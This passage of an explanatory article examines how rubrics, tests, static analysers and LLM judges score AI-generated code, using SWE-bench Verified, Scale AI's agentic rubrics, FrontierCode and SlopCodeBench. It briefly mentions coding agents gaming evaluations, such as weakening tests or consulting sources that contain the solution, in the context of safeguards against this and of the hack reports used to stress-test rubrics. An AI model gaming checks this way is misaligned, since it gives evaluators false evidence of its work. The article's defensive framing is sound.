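# Scoring the quality of AI-generated code with rubrics

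## What tests measure and what quality rubrics measure

A code quality rubric is a written set of criteria for grading code. Each criterion is one checkable statement, such as "no public function changes its signature", with a scale and usually a weight. Criteria about the same quality form a dimension, such as structure, documentation or error handling. The code being graded increasingly comes from large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers and companies use rubrics to compare these models, choose among a model's answers and train new models.

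Most published scores for coding models come from running the code to see whether it works, not from applying a rubric. People often confuse the two kinds of score, taking a high rubric score as a sign that the code works or a passed test as a sign that the code is good.

### Running the code

Functional correctness means that code does what the task requires when it runs. Evaluators measure it with a test suite, a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. The verdict is pass or fail, and nobody has to read the code.

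The best-known benchmark of this sort is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. It contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each task is based on an issue, usually a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved. A coding agent (an LLM that can open files and run commands) receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It must produce a patch, which is a set of changes to that code, and it never sees the tests. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they show whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

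One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before assigning it a value. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on that expression and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1).

To build the benchmark, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, three to a task, because many had tests that rejected valid fixes or issue descriptions that were too vague. At release, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks that remained. Most of the tasks are small. The screeners estimated that 196 of them would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

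### What a passing patch can still get wrong

One patch for the SymPy bug might give the missing variable a value in one line. Another might copy the whole function, edit the copy and add a special case for the expression in the bug report. Both get full credit if they return the right answer and break nothing that the older tests cover, but the second would make `kernS` harder to change later.

Functional tests don't measure security or speed either. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, collects the evidence. When Pearce and colleagues prompted GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, with scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses, about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. That figure doesn't show whether the programs worked, but on BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs, attacks succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs.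 On a benchmark of running time, GPT-4's code took on average 3.12 times as long as the human reference solutions. Liu and colleagues found style and maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 solutions from ChatGPT.

Those models are old now, and the problem has partly gone away. Kadam also tested thirteen current models and found that maintainability and security rise with general capability, while efficiency does not. But on SusVibes, a benchmark that checks the security of changes to real projects, the leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten.

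### The ISO vocabulary

Code quality beyond correctness is partly a matter of taste, but software engineers have a standard vocabulary for it. The current edition of ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, lists nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety (ISO, 2023).

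Functional suitability is how well a product's functions meet its users' needs, and functional correctness is one part of it. In ISO's sense, a correct product gives its users accurate results on whatever input they give it, whereas a test suite checks only a few inputs chosen in advance.

Maintainability is how effectively and efficiently the people responsible for a product can modify it. Its five parts, as listed in arc42's *Q42 for ISO users*, an online guide to the standard, are modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. Rubric criteria about structure and documentation fall under maintainability. A note in the standard allows the term to mean either a property of the product or what maintainers experience when they work on it. Someone who grades code by reading it judges the property, which may not predict the experience.

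Reliability means performing the specified functions over a specified period without interruptions or failures. It includes fault tolerance, the ability to keep operating as intended when hardware or other software goes wrong. Criteria about error handling fit best under fault tolerance. Security covers resistance to attack and control over who can see or change data.

ISO wrote these definitions for whole products in use, so they fit a single patch only loosely. Kadam adapts the model to source code by keeping only four characteristics. Functional suitability becomes correctness under test, maintainability becomes naming, structure, complexity, style and documentation, performance efficiency becomes running time and memory, and security becomes the presence of known types of vulnerability. Kadam drops reliability, arguing that evaluators can rarely measure it on a task the size of one function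 or one repository. That choice is defensible for a review, but it leaves error handling, which code rubrics commonly include, without a clear category in the research.

### What researchers study and what engineers want

Researchers have not spread their effort evenly over these qualities. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work on the non-functional quality of generated code, meaning every quality other than functional correctness. A revised version of the study, with a search from January 2026, covers 109 papers. Interest rose quickly, from 4 papers in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Two of the authors sorted the papers under the headings of ISO/IEC 25010, with readability as an extra heading because the standard has none. Security accounts for 33.6%, performance efficiency for 23.3%,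 maintainability for 17.2% and readability for 12.9%. Reliability gets 5.2%. (A paper could fall under several headings and the shares still add up to about 100%, so these are probably shares of all the classifications and not of the papers. The order is the same either way.)

The team then held two online workshops with practitioners, who ordered their priorities differently, putting maintainability and readability first. One company was most worried about maintainability in large codebases, some with parts 10 to 15 years old. Another had found that small pieces of generated code were generally acceptable, while larger systems were hard to read and maintain. Participants did raise security, particularly for C and C++, but they worried more about a growing volume of code that works today and that nobody on their teams understands.

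This is weak evidence for a ranking. The fifteen participants, three of whom wrote the study, came from seven organisations, most of them in a single network of companies and universities. The order comes from the authors' notes on an open discussion, not from a vote. However, each session opened with a presentation of the literature review, which should, if anything, have steered the discussion towards security and speed.

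Sun and colleagues plausibly attribute the mismatch to researchers studying what existing tools can measure. A clock measures running time and a scanner finds known vulnerability patterns, but no accepted tool measures whether the next engineer will understand the code. Papers also use "readability", "maintainability" and "code quality" interchangeably and define them by whatever tool is at hand, so two maintainability scores may measure very different things.

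In the last part of the study, the team had three LLMs patch real software issues, using prompts and feedback that asked for better security, maintainability and efficiency, but the results were unstable. A developer who asks for maintainable code still has to check whether the code is maintainable, and a rubric is one way to do that.

### Graders and uses

Human reviewers are the natural reference point for applying the criteria, since they will have to work with the code, but they are slow and expensive. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) to review patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if peers rated their reviews highly. They covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects, which account for 95 of its 500 tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing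 PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that many pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) that pass the benchmark's tests would not be merged, meaning accepted into the project.

Static analysers, such as SonarQube, CodeQL and Pylint, inspect code without running it and report rule violations or complexity figures. They take few resources to run and their rules are explicit, but they miss a good deal. Among the papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed, some relied on analysers and reported low complexity and reasonable structure in generated code, while others added a manual review and found code that was verbose or badly organised.

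The newest grader is the LLM judge, a language model that reads code against a rubric and returns a grade. It can apply criteria that analysers can't check, such as whether a comment gives the reason for an odd design choice, and it costs far less than a maintainer's review. But its grades have their own distortions. Kadam notes, for example, that an answer's length affects them. Judges and analysers can also disagree. When Kadam had models revise their code in response to an analyser's warnings, the number of warnings fell, but an LLM judge rated the revised code lower for every model.

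Evaluators often combine different kinds of graders. For example, FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, uses both unit tests (small tests of individual pieces of code) and rubrics. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what counts as an acceptable change in their own project.

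The most visible use of the resulting scores is comparing models. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, charts models by their rubric score on 100 of these tasks and omits the separate pass rate that Cognition also publishes. Developers can also use scores to choose among solutions through best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several solutions to one problem and a ranking program keeps the one that scores highest. Kadam ran this with four, eight and sixteen attempts, using a ranker that gave weight to analyser results. Finally, a developer can use the score as a training reward, which makes high-scoring kinds of code more likely in future. A faulty score does the most damage in training because it affects everything the model writes afterwards, whereas a faulty leaderboard misleads only the people who read it.

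### The ceiling on pass rates

By 2026 the older benchmarks no longer separated the best models. This happened first with HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for single short functions. Progress on SWE-bench Verified still looked slow in February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a best score of 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Scores then rose sharply. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests AI models, lists Claude Opus 5 in first place on September 1, 2026 with 97.0%, and seven models at 95% or higher, which puts the top seven within ten tasks of one another on a 500-task benchmark. GPT-5, from 2025, had scored 69.0% in the same setup. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

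OpenAI had already stopped reporting the benchmark's scores in February, because some tests reject correct fixes and models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation after finding about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks flawed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

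One could answer all this by writing better and harder tests, and benchmark builders are doing so. Harder tests spread the models out again, but they still cannot tell a clean patch from a messy one that behaves the same. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the company Snorkel AI, illustrates the point because its pass rates are nowhere near a ceiling. It publishes a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate. The tasteful rate also takes account of a taste judge's score and of design preferences in task-specific rubrics, which are rubrics written for one programming task. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gave both rates for four models in July:

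| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

When design counts, GPT-5.5 keeps 28% of its basic rate and drops from first of the four models to last, while Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each keep about 63%. The new order is not necessarily better, because a judge with unusual preferences could also change the rankings.

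## How a rubric turns code into a number

A rubric's wording partly determines how far a judge's preferences can move a ranking. A judge has almost complete discretion in scoring a criterion like "the code is elegant" but almost none in scoring "no public function changes its signature." Other choices behind a score can matter as much as wording, and some combinations of them rank a broken patch above a working one.

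### General and task-specific criteria

A general rubric applies the same criteria to all code, so its author writes it once. A task-specific rubric takes new work for every task, but it can name the file to change, the helper function to reuse and the edge case to cover.

The most direct comparison of general and task-specific rubrics is *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), which had language models mark students' code and compared the marks with those of two human graders. One of the general rubrics gives 10 points for program format, 15 each for running time and memory use, and 30 each for general correctness and edge cases. The task-specific rubrics are closer to a teacher's mark scheme. The one for a Java exam question about reading cricket players from a file gives one mark for each of nine steps, including "create an empty list", "ignore the first line" and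 "close the file". One student tried to create the list with `new List`, which Java doesn't allow because `List` is an interface. The graders took off the mark for that step and gave the other eight.

On 150 submissions to 25 algorithm exercises, the models' marks had a correlation of 0.825 with the human marks when the rubrics were task-specific, against 0.562 when the same method used a general rubric (1 would mean that the two sets of marks rise and fall in exact proportion). On 80 answers to the Java exam, the two kinds of rubric did about equally well, at 0.900 and 0.904. Only the first dataset therefore supports Pathak and colleagues' conclusion that task-specific rubrics clearly outperform the alternatives. They describe the exam question as spelling out what to implement and leaving little room for different approaches, so a general rubric may have left out less that mattered.

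Even the larger gap overstates how much the rubric helped. The human graders, two final-year students, marked the code with the task-specific rubrics, which favored a model given the same rubrics over one without them. Part of the 0.825 reflects only the tendency of graders with the same instructions to agree. The study also graded student code for its logic, and its main method had the model ignore syntax errors. It is therefore decent evidence that a task-specific rubric helps a judge decide whether an algorithm is right, but it has little bearing on whether such a rubric helps with structure or documentation in a professional codebase.

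One of the algorithm exercises, checking whether two strings are anagrams, shows how much work the task-specific approach takes. The rubric has three separate mark schemes, for students who count letters in one table, count them in two tables or sort both strings, and a model first has to work out which approach the student took. A student who used a fourth correct method would fit none of the schemes. Most changes to a large codebase allow many more solutions than an anagram check does, so rubrics for real patches need criteria that hold for solutions the rubric writers haven't thought of.

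### Who writes the criteria

Maintainers can write the criteria, but at FrontierCode's rate of more than 40 hours a task, a thousand tasks would take one person about twenty years. Anyone who needs enough rubrics for training will probably have a model write them.

A model that writes a rubric from the issue text alone often leaves out the project's own interfaces and conventions. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) let the model explore the code first. The team works at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in rubrics.

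Their rubric writer is an agent, in the main experiments Claude Sonnet 4.5, with tools to browse files, edit them and run commands. It gets the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. It can read the code and the existing tests but has no access to the hidden tests, the developers' fix or the project's version history. In at most 30 turns it has to produce a patch that adds a single file, `rubrics.yaml`, instead of a fix. The file lists short criteria on four axes, which is the team's word for dimensions:

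- File Change (4 to 8 criteria) covers whether the edits are minimal, local and sufficient for the fix.
- Spec Alignment (3 to 6) covers whether the patch meets the requirements in the issue.
- Integrity (3 to 6) rules out cheating and collateral damage, such as weakened tests, mass renaming and needless changes to dependencies.
- Runtime (3 to 6) covers whether the code would behave as intended when it runs, without obvious errors.

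Each task therefore has 13 to 26 criteria. If the agent submits a file that a program can't parse, every candidate patch for that task scores zero. None of the axes covers documentation or readability, so these rubrics measure correctness and restraint more than maintainability as the ISO standard defines it.

The machine-written criteria are usable but uneven. When Raghavendra and colleagues graded the developers' own fixes, the averages were above 0.8 out of 1 on most axes. File Change was the recurring exception, because the rubrics were often stricter about where to make an edit than the developers' fix was. The team also had GPT-5 sort the rubrics' judgments for 100 tasks into useful and not useful. Among patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, 54% of the failed criteria pointed to something substantive, such as a missed root cause or an untested edge case. The other 46%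 were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the issue or the tests. This split is rough because a model did the sorting.

### Scales, weights and blockers

Each criterion needs a scale. Scale AI's judge answers only yes or no, and the graders of the Java exam likewise gave a two-mark step either two marks or none. A graded scale, say 0 to 4, can record that a patch handles an error only partly, but then the judge has to decide what separates a 2 from a 3. FrontierCode combines the two approaches for the qualities that an LLM judges. The model returns a score, and the criterion counts as met if the score reaches a threshold.

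Weights then fix how much each criterion counts. In Scale AI's rubrics a weight of 1 means nice to have, 2 means important and 3 means must have. The score is the weighted average of the verdicts:

S = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ

wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is its verdict, 1 if the patch meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. On a graded scale, sᵢ can also be a fraction between 0 and 1. S is always between 0 and 1. An ordinary program should compute the sum. Pathak and colleagues did not have the LLM judge do it, because LLMs are unreliable at arithmetic.

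Suppose a rubric for the SymPy crash has six criteria whose weights add up to 12. One patch sets the missing variable in a single clean line, but to the wrong value, so `kernS` returns the wrong answer. The other patch makes `kernS` return the right answer, but it uses a copied function and a special case, with no explanation of either.

| Criterion | Weight | Tidy patch | Working patch |
|---|---|---|---|
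| Fixes the bug | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Breaks nothing | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Handles errors | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays in scope | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear structure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Documented | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

The tidy patch that doesn't fix the bug scores higher than the working patch, even though every criterion was judged correctly and "fixes the bug" already has the highest weight the scale allows. The formula adds up the weights of the criteria each patch failed, which come to 3 points for the tidy patch and 4 for the working one.

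Giving "fixes the bug" a higher weight would help here. At 4 the two patches tie, and at 5 the working patch wins 10/14 to 9/14. But to guarantee that every patch that fixes the bug outscores every patch that doesn't, the criterion's weight would have to be above 9, the total weight of all the other criteria.

A blocker, a criterion whose failure sets the whole score to zero, does the same job more directly. With "fixes the bug" as a blocker, the tidy patch scores 0 and the working patch still scores 0.67. But a patch that nearly solves the problem then scores the same as an empty file, which matters if the score is meant to measure progress. The judge's errors also have a larger effect. A wrong verdict on "documented" moves the score by 1/12, whereas a wrong verdict on a blocker can reduce it to zero.

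Scale AI's formula has no blockers, even though it labels the top weight "must have". In a rubric of sixteen criteria with an average weight of 2, a patch that fails one must-have criterion and meets all the others scores 29/32, or about 0.91. The problem is usually milder in practice, because a patch that doesn't fix the bug tends to fail several criteria, and the scores track the hidden tests fairly well.

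The number of criteria on an axis also acts as a weight. Suppose the agent writes eight criteria for File Change, which covers where the edits should go, and three for each of the other three axes, all with the same weight. File Change then decides 8/17 of the score, or 47%, and Spec Alignment, which covers whether the patch does what the issue requires, decides 18%. Nobody chose that ratio, which results from how many criteria the agent happened to write for each axis.

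### What the judge receives

Scale AI's judge, GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, receives the issue, the rubric and the final patch. It doesn't get the rest of the codebase or run any code, so the criteria have to supply any other information it needs about the project. This makes the rubric writer's exploration of the codebase especially important. The judge can check the patch against a criterion that names the function that should handle an empty list, but "Follows project conventions" is close to useless without the codebase. The Runtime verdicts suffer most, because the judge has to work out from reading alone whether the code would crash.

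Raghavendra and colleagues also withhold from the judge the record of how the coding agent reached its patch, including its reasoning and the commands it ran. Earlier research had found that an agent's reasoning can unduly sway a judge. The drawback is that the judge can't tell whether the agent tried out its fix.

Scores also depend on how much of the rubric a judge applies at once. Pathak and colleagues had a model grade the Java exam in two ways, either against the whole rubric in a single pass or one criterion at a time, with a separate call for each. Grading one criterion at a time gave marks that were on average 11.5 lower than the human graders', out of a total of 35, while the single-pass marks were about 3 higher. The criterion-by-criterion marks also correlated less strongly with the human marks, at 0.742 against 0.912 for the single pass.

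The authors attribute the lower correlation to strictness. When the model judged one criterion at a time, it gave zero unless the code fully met that criterion, while the human graders had been lenient. Strictness alone can't explain the result, because taking the same number of marks off every answer wouldn't change the correlation. The one-at-a-time judge must also have been harsher on some answers than on others. It's unclear whether this carries over to current models. The experiment used small or outdated ones, mainly GPT-4o mini, and a stronger judge may well grade single criteria more sensibly.

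### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode differs from Scale AI's method at almost every step. Maintainers write the criteria, programs do as much of the grading as they can, and a solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Cognition launched it in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those of SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and has to infer the rest from the code, as an outside contributor would.

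The rubrics cover six axes:

| Axis | What it covers | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Whether the patch solves the problem | Tests that the agent hasn't seen |
| Regression safety | Whether it breaks existing code | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Whether it passes the project's build and style checks | Commands that must finish without an error |
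| Test correctness | Whether the agent's own tests capture the intended behaviour | The agent's tests must fail on the old code |
| Scope | Whether it touches only what it needs to | Limits on files and changed lines, sometimes with an LLM check |
| Code quality | Whether it follows conventions and sound design and stays readable | An LLM judge, with a threshold |

Most of the scoring doesn't depend on a model's opinion. A FrontierCode score therefore combines test results with judged quality, and it is better evidence of whether the code works than a score based only on reading the code.

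FrontierCode's most inventive check is on the tests that coding agents usually write along with their patches. It runs these tests on the old, unfixed code, where they must fail, because a test that passes whatever the code does is worthless. This applies SWE-bench's fail-to-pass idea to the agent's own tests and needs no LLM judge. The check catches empty tests better than shallow ones. If the task is to add a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing interesting about it.

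Fixed tests can reject a good solution because it uses a different function name or words an error message differently. For open-ended tasks, Cognition uses a tool called mutagent, in which an LLM edits the tests, or sometimes the application code, to fit the agent's solution before the tests run. This is a sensible approach, but it makes a supposedly mechanical part of the grading depend on an LLM, which could hide a real failure by adapting a test too generously.

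Each maintainer decides which criteria are blockers, and a patch passes if it meets every blocker. Correctness checks are blockers, as are some limits on scope and performance. Style, type safety and readability are usually non-blockers, which only add to the score. The score of a passing patch is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

One published task shows how demanding a blocker can be. A C++ tool prints warnings in many places, each time by writing "warning:" and a message to standard error, the channel programs use for diagnostics. The agent has to create a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` that adds the prefix, and use it for every warning in the codebase. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the helper and the rest straight to standard error. The user sees the same text either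 way. But if someone later changes the helper, for example to write to a log file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the file. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

The complaint is fair, and a careful reviewer would probably raise it. It is more debatable whether the code should get the same score as a patch that doesn't compile. Under this scoring, code that works correctly today can get a zero on FrontierCode.

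### Testing the rubric itself

A unit test has a bug if it accepts a wrong solution or rejects a right one, and either mistake is fairly easy to spot. A rubric can also rank two acceptable solutions in the wrong order. Cognition therefore has each task's author attack the rubric before anyone uses it, an exercise it calls a hack report. The author first tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. If that works, the rubric is too loose. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution, and the rubric is too rigid if it fails that one. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, also looks for ways to cheat.

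The author then calibrates the rubric by writing four different solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. If a mediocre solution and an excellent one get the same score, the weights or the criteria need work. An experienced contributor and then a Cognition researcher review the result. For a random subset of tasks, researchers also solve the task themselves to see whether the instructions are clear.

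This is far more checking than Scale AI's rubrics get, since nobody corrects those before use. But the same person writes the rubric and the four solutions, so calibration shows only that the scores match one maintainer's ordering. A second maintainer of the same project might order the solutions differently.

Cognition reports an 81% improvement in accuracy from all this, but it describes the figure in two different ways. One is a lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions accepted) than SWE-Bench Pro, and the other is fewer misclassifications of any kind than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't check which is correct, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data.

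### FrontierCode's scores, June to November 2026

Cognition runs each model five times on every task at each reasoning setting, averages the results and publishes the score from the best setting. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest (called Main) and 13.4% on the 50 hardest (Diamond). GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8% on the three sets.

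Those numbers are now history. Version 1.1 followed, which, as Epoch AI describes it, also gives a zero to any run in which the agent made unfair use of the internet, for example by consulting a source that contains the solution. By October the best scores on its Main set were above 50%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, introduced harder tasks and gave these scores for eight models, each at its best reasoning setting:

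| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that Sol nearly matches Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at a quarter of the price per token.

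The gap between the best and worst of the eight models grew from about 11 points in version 1.1 to about 28 in version 2.0. One reason is that the tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Another is probably that the tasks include 43% more blockers, and a patch has to clear them all. Suppose one model clears any given blocker 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, and that the blockers are independent (in reality they won't be). With 10 blockers, the first model gets through 60% of tasks and the second 35%. With 14 blockers, the figures are 49% and 23%. The first model now gets through more than twice as many tasks as the second, although neither model has changed. Comparing percentages from different versions of the benchmark therefore can't show whether models have improved.

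Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning correctness conditions that the task description doesn't state but that an agent could work out from the instructions and the code. For instance, if the description reports a bug in one place and neighbouring code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A test suite could also check such conditions, so the new criteria move the benchmark towards stricter correctness at least as much as towards style.

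FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch, but its standard may also have become stricter than maintainers' own. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Some of these differences may arise only because a task combines several changes or starts from a new request. But Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, including a security vulnerability that it reported to the maintainers. This suggests that some code the maintainers accepted would fail the benchmark.

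Cognition also competes in the market it measures, since it sells Devin and trains its own coding models. In September, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised one of those models with its score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. There is no sign that Cognition tilted the benchmark towards its own product. SWE-2 was third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, and Cognition published both figures side by side. But Cognition chooses the tasks, approves the rubrics and runs the grading, and outsiders can't inspect a task's weights and blockers to see what earned a given score.

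## Structure: how the code is organised

Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero on FrontierCode's `LOG_WARNING()` task because of a flaw in structure, meaning how code is divided into parts and how those parts depend on one another. The flaw didn't change what the program printed. Within a function, structure is mostly a matter of length and branching. Across a codebase, it covers duplication, the division into modules (files or groups of files with one job) and the dependencies between them. A patch also has a structure, because it can touch only what the task requires or spread into unrelated code.

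Structure mainly affects how easily the next person or agent can change the code. It is different from formatting, such as indentation and line breaks, which affects how code looks and which a program can fix without changing what depends on what. The project behind the `LOG_WARNING()` task has a build command that fixes formatting automatically. Structure is also distinct from correctness, since two programs with very different structures can produce identical output for every input.

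### Branches inside a function

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. For an ordinary function it equals the number of decision points plus one. This Python function returns the first invoice that needs chasing:

```python
def first_overdue(invoices, today):
    for invoice in invoices:
        if invoice.paid:
            continue
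        if invoice.due < today and not invoice.disputed:
            return invoice
    return None
```

The loop, the two `if` statements and the `and` make four decision points, so the complexity is 5. The five paths correspond to an empty list, a paid invoice, an unpaid invoice that isn't due yet, an overdue one that the customer disputes and an overdue one that the customer doesn't dispute. (Some analysers ignore `and` and would report 4.)

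A rubric can include a criterion such as "no new function has a cyclomatic complexity above 10", which a static analyser can check without an LLM judge. But cyclomatic complexity is only a rough measure of how hard code is to understand. A function that translates twenty country codes with twenty `if` statements in a row has a complexity of 21 but is easy to follow. A function with three nested loops has a complexity of only 4 and may be much harder to understand.

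### Copies and shared helpers

Duplication is the easiest property of a whole codebase to measure. A clone detector finds matching stretches of code and reports the share of lines they make up. Copies matter because a bug in code that appears in four places has to be fixed in all four. Analysers can also measure dependencies, for instance by counting how many other classes each class uses.

Some criteria at this level, such as "uses the existing date parser instead of writing a new one", require knowledge of the project. Cognition lists reusing existing abstractions and following the project's conventions among the unstated constraints that coding agents should respect.

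The `LOG_WARNING()` task is a hard case because no standard metric catches the flaw. The maintainer wanted a multi-line warning to go through one call to the helper:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it only with old files.\n";
```

Opus 4.8 wrote code of this form instead, where `std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
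std::cerr << "Use it only with old files.\n";
```

Neither version contains a branch, so their cyclomatic complexity is equal. They touch the same files, and a clone detector would not distinguish them. But every multi-line warning in the split version assumes that `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` are the same stream, although the helper was meant to keep the choice of stream in one place.

The model's choice is understandable, because calling the helper once per line would repeat the "warning:" prefix and the task description didn't mention multi-line messages. But the description did ask for a helper to "encapsulate" all warnings, and an engineer who took that word seriously would send the whole message through it. A grader using a general criterion like "the code is modular" would probably miss this, since the patch does create and use a helper. The criterion has to name the assumption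 to look for, so whoever writes it must know the project or have thought about how the helper might change.

### Scope: what a patch leaves alone

Scope is easier to automate. Cognition's scope criteria can cap the number of changed lines, limit the net growth of the code, and list files that a patch must not touch or must delete. An optional LLM check covers where a change is made or what kind of change it is, for example whether it stays inside one function.

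The best patch is not always the smallest, so a scope limit has to allow for everything the task implies, including fixes to the same bug in neighbouring code. For example, the `LOG_WARNING()` task requires a change to every warning in the codebase, so a tight limit on the number of files changed would fail a correct patch.

### SlopCodeBench: agents extending their own code

These measures describe code at one moment, but the argument for caring about structure is that it affects later work on the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making agents build on their own design decisions. Its 36 problems each have three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends its own code to meet a new specification at each later one.

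In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, later ones add searches by syntax and automatic fixes, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program early on will have a lot to rewrite. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, and the agent never sees the tests. It also keeps no memory of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out the design from the code.

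Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function f gets a mass that combines its cyclomatic complexity (CC) with its number of source lines (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

The invoice function above has a complexity of 5 and seven lines, so its mass is 5 × √7, or about 13. In one SlopCodeBench problem, Opus 4.7 wrote a `main()` function with a complexity of 13 and 38 lines, for a mass of about 80. By the eighth checkpoint, it had grown to a complexity of 92 and 240 lines, for a mass of about 1,425. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with a hand-written loop that handled seven options in nearly identical pairs of branches. If the rest of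 the program were twenty functions like the invoice one, erosion would have risen from 0.23 to 0.84.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either are clones or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and neither depends on whether the code works.

The team ran 15 models with a prompt that asked only for a working solution. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed.

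Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each. Agent code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the repositories. Human code also declined over time, as erosion rose in 53% of the repositories with enough history to judge and verbosity rose in 68%, not far below the agents' 75.5%.

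The agents' code got worse about five times faster per checkpoint on erosion and six to seven times faster on verbosity. I would put less weight on those ratios than on the levels, because a new feature makes up much more of a small program than of a mature library, so the same amount of bad code moves the agents' averages much further.

### Asking for clean code

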